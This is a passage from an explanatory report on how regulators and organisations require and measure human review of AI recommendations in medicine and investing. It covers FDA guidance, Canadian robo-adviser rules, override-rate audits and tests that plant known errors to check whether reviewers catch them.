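*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's latest guidance on these criteria. The revision is dated 6 January and replaced a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the data required, and how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the professional. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure and shows how the patient's record matches the criteria in a practice guideline. A doctor can check those criteria one by one, which is much easier than working out why a heat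 map highlights a particular area.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A tool that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device. A sepsis alert would probably be a device for the same reason. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA hasn't explained when a decision counts as urgent. FDA cites only one source, a 2004 conference paper, for its claim that automation bias increases when people must act quickly.

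If a product fails the test, FDA can regulate it as a device, but failing alone doesn't keep it off the market. Software that marks mammograms fails the first criterion even if a radiologist can easily check the marks.

The guidance also relaxes FDA's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad treatments to fill out a list, but a doctor who sees one recommendation has nothing to compare it with, and the developer has to be right that no other option is appropriate.

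The review test depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, so a product does not lose its exemption because the doctors at one hospital never open the explanation. FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their design meets this fourth criterion.

### Who answers for a robo-adviser's portfolio

Canada comes closest to requiring a person to check each robo-adviser customer's portfolio. *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice* (2015), from the Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body for provincial regulators, describes the approved services as hybrids. Software collects a client's answers and proposes a portfolio, then a registered human adviser reviews the client's profile and is responsible for ensuring the portfolio is suitable. At most of these firms, the adviser also spoke or wrote to every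 new client. At the others, an adviser called when a client gave contradictory answers or set off a similar trigger.

The regulators also said that a good questionnaire doesn't let clients finish while their answers conflict, for example if they want maximum growth and very little risk. It should also remind them that a human adviser is available. At least once a year, the service should ask clients to update their details, and the adviser must review any changes. This could reveal that a customer has decided to buy a house but still has the deposit in shares.

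The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024) applies existing law to newer AI systems. Firms may use AI to research investments if an adviser treats the results as one input and doesn't act on them automatically. Software may carry out some decisions, such as rebalancing a portfolio within narrow limits, without direct human intervention, but the regulators expect firms to consult them first. The regulators do not believe that current AI can replace the human adviser as the decision-maker and consistently meet the legal requirements.

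Other jurisdictions put the duty on the firm and don't generally require a person to approve each portfolio.

| | Must a person approve each client's portfolio? | Main duties towards the client |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, for the approved hybrid services | Suitable advice, a meaningful exchange with the client, access to a human adviser |
| United States | No | A fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest. Staff guidance from 2017 covers clear disclosure and questionnaires that deal with contradictory answers. |
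| United Kingdom | No | Suitable advice and, since 2023, a Consumer Duty that includes checking whether customers can understand what the firm tells them |
| EU | No | Suitable advice, for which the firm remains fully responsible when software produces it. Regulators also expect it to explain how far people are involved. |

Of these rules, only the British duty suggests testing the screen on customers, but a customer may understand a recommendation and still never question it.

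The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed another rule in July 2023. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), it aimed to stop firms from using predictive analytics, including AI, to steer investors in ways that benefited the firm at their expense. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future action would start with a new proposal. The rule would have addressed firms' motives more than whether customers check the advice, which can be wrong even when the firm is honest.

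### General chat assistants

Chat assistants fit these rules badly, because the rules depend largely on what a product is for. FDA says that software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about their care meets the definition of a device, and that its existing policies for such software apply. But the 2026 guidance doesn't cover consumer tools in detail, an omission that Covington also criticizes. A company that sells a general assistant can say the assistant isn't intended for diagnosis, even if many customers ask it about their symptoms.

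The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. A general assistant isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about chest pain, and a person who uses it at home isn't a deployer under the Act. Marketing the same model as a diagnostic tool can make it high-risk. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these don't include giving users the means of oversight that Article 14 describes.

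In finance, a registered firm that adds a chat assistant to its service remains responsible for the advice. Whether a general assistant's answer about a pension counts as regulated advice is less clear, and can depend on how personal the recommendation is and what business the company is in. People who ask these assistants about money or symptoms currently do most of the checking themselves and have less legal protection than a radiologist's patients.

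### Does a required reviewer catch errors?

Rules on human review rest on the assumption that reviewers will catch errors, and the experiments give it mixed support. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, but the clinicians who read knee scans with AI help did better than the AI alone. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that there is no evidence that such oversight works. That claim is too strong, because human review works in some settings, but a law that requires it everywhere doesn't distinguish those settings from the others.

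A more serious objection is that the reviewer may take the blame for errors they had no chance of catching. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, called this a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

If a Canadian firm gives each human adviser 2,000 clients and each client's yearly update takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 333 hours a year, which is manageable. With 20,000 clients, they would take 3,333 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. The adviser would still be responsible for every portfolio but would have time only to click through most of them. The Canadian regulators anticipated this problem and require firms to have enough advisers as they grow, though the notice gives no number.

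Ben Green, who ran the loan-default experiment with Yiling Chen, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can also make a bad algorithm look acceptable. The promise that a person will have the final say can reassure an official who might otherwise have refused to buy it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar warning against treating oversight as "a panacea". Green proposed requiring government agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before the agencies adopt it.

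Defenders of human review can accept most of this and reply that organisations can design review well and measure how well it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests for the AI Act that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a system has an override button and that the staff attended a course. All the physicians in the first Pakistani trial would have passed a checklist, but their AI training did not prevent the harm from flawed advice.

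Having a doctor review every result shouldn't count for much as a safety measure unless the hospital has measured roughly what share of the tool's errors its doctors catch.

### Override rates and audits

Most software can record how often users reject its advice, but that number means little until someone finds out which of the rejected recommendations were wrong. For example, two hypothetical hospitals each receive 10,000 recommendations a year from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

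| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 200) | 100 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 9,800) | 300 | 392 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 100 | 192 |

Doctors at hospital B override right and wrong advice at the same rate, so their overrides are no better than chance. Reviewing 100 overrides at each hospital would be enough to reveal the difference, since about 25 would be justified at A and about 2 at B.

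Even hospital A's doctors make three wrong overrides for every error they correct, so their overrides are worthwhile only if a missed error is more than three times as bad as a wrong override. At hospital B, a missed error would have to be more than 49 times as bad.

Finding the errors that doctors accepted is harder, because they are scattered among thousands of good recommendations. If hospital A audits 500 accepted recommendations at random, it should find about five errors. If it found five, it could conclude only that its doctors catch between 31% and 76% of the tool's errors. The 500 checks would take 25 hours at three minutes each.

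The auditor should judge each case before seeing the tool's answer, or the auditor may make the same mistake the audit is meant to find. Waiting for patients' outcomes isn't a good substitute. A biopsy soon shows whether the tool was right to call something "harmless", but doctors usually order one only when they override that answer. The hospital's records will therefore contain many of the tool's errors that doctors caught and few of those they missed.

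A financial firm can't check its software's advice against a later laboratory result, but it can phone a sample of clients, confirm their income, savings and plans, and ask a planner who hasn't seen the software's portfolio what would suit them. Because competent planners differ, the audit should count only clear mismatches, such as money for a house deposit next year being invested mostly in shares. The Canadian regulators recommend ongoing sampling for a simpler task, checking client reports that AI systems help produce.

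Software can also log how long a user spends on a recommendation and whether they open the scan, the record or the source. A doctor who accepts a result in two seconds without opening the patient's record hasn't checked the result against it. A long delay shows much less, because the doctor may have answered the phone. Some cases are obvious, so a quick decision isn't always a fault. If managers set a minimum time, staff will learn to wait for it, and the measure will stop being useful. These logs work best for deciding which accepted recommendations to audit.

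### Inserting known errors

Airport security measures attention more directly. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It then displays a message telling the screener that they caught or missed a test image. Supervisors can use the results to calculate each screener's detection rate without waiting for a real weapon, which most screeners may never see.

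The inserted images also make targets less rare, which probably helps by itself. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching simulated baggage images missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare.

A hospital could test its doctors in a similar way by inserting 50 cases in which the tool's recommendation is known to be wrong. If the doctors caught 25, the estimated catch rate would be 50%, with a range of about 36% to 64%. This estimate is more precise than the one from the audit of 500 accepted recommendations and takes about a tenth of the time. The test also helps to interpret changes in the override rate. If overrides fall from 4% to 2% over a year, the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. A steady catch rate on the inserted errors would suggest that the tool had improved.

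The precedent is inexact because a screener looks for the weapon itself, while a doctor has to notice that a recommendation doesn't fit the patient. The estimate is useful only if the inserted errors resemble the tool's real ones, so the best source is the tool's own past mistakes. Mistakes invented by a manager may be far too obvious. The hospital should also include old cases where the tool was right, so that doctors who recognize an old case don't automatically know to override the tool.

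Researchers can plant errors in written cases because no patient is waiting for treatment. Changing the advice about a current hospital patient would be dangerous, because the doctor might act on it before the correction arrived, or the software might fail to send the correction. A safer test uses an anonymous scan from a past patient whose diagnosis is known. The scan enters the doctor's queue like any other, but the software blocks any resulting order or prescription and tells the doctor it was a test as soon as they answer. The case never enters a current patient's record. Emergency queues should be exempt, because even a harmless test could delay urgent care.

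Tests can also cause under-reliance. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and the hospital adds one deliberately wrong result as a test for every 100 real results, doctors will see about twice as many errors as the tool makes. Telling them straight away which errors were tests lets them discount those when they judge the tool.

Staff should know that tests occur and who will see the results, but not when the tests will happen. A doctor who expects punishment for missing a planted error has reason to override any slightly doubtful advice, which would lead to unnecessary scans. Even with 50 tests, the uncertainty range for a whole department is 28 percentage points wide, so ranking individual doctors on a handful each would be unfair as well as harmful. Using patients' old scans in tests poses no medical risk to them, but their privacy needs protection. Planting an error in a current patient's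 care would require that patient's informed consent, and patients seem to have little reason to give it when safer tests exist.

In investing, the easiest people to test are the firm's own advisers. A Canadian firm could send them invented client files, some with a portfolio that contradicts the client's answers, and count how many of those portfolios they stop. Testing customers is harder because secretly sending them a bad recommendation would probably breach the firm's duty to them, and prices could move before the firm corrected the trade. The firm could instead offer customers a practice account with pretend money and tell them that one of the next five recommendations contains a mistake. This warning would make them look harder than usual, so their scores would show whether they can find such a mistake. Activity in their real accounts would show only whether they ever open the page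 where a mistake might appear.
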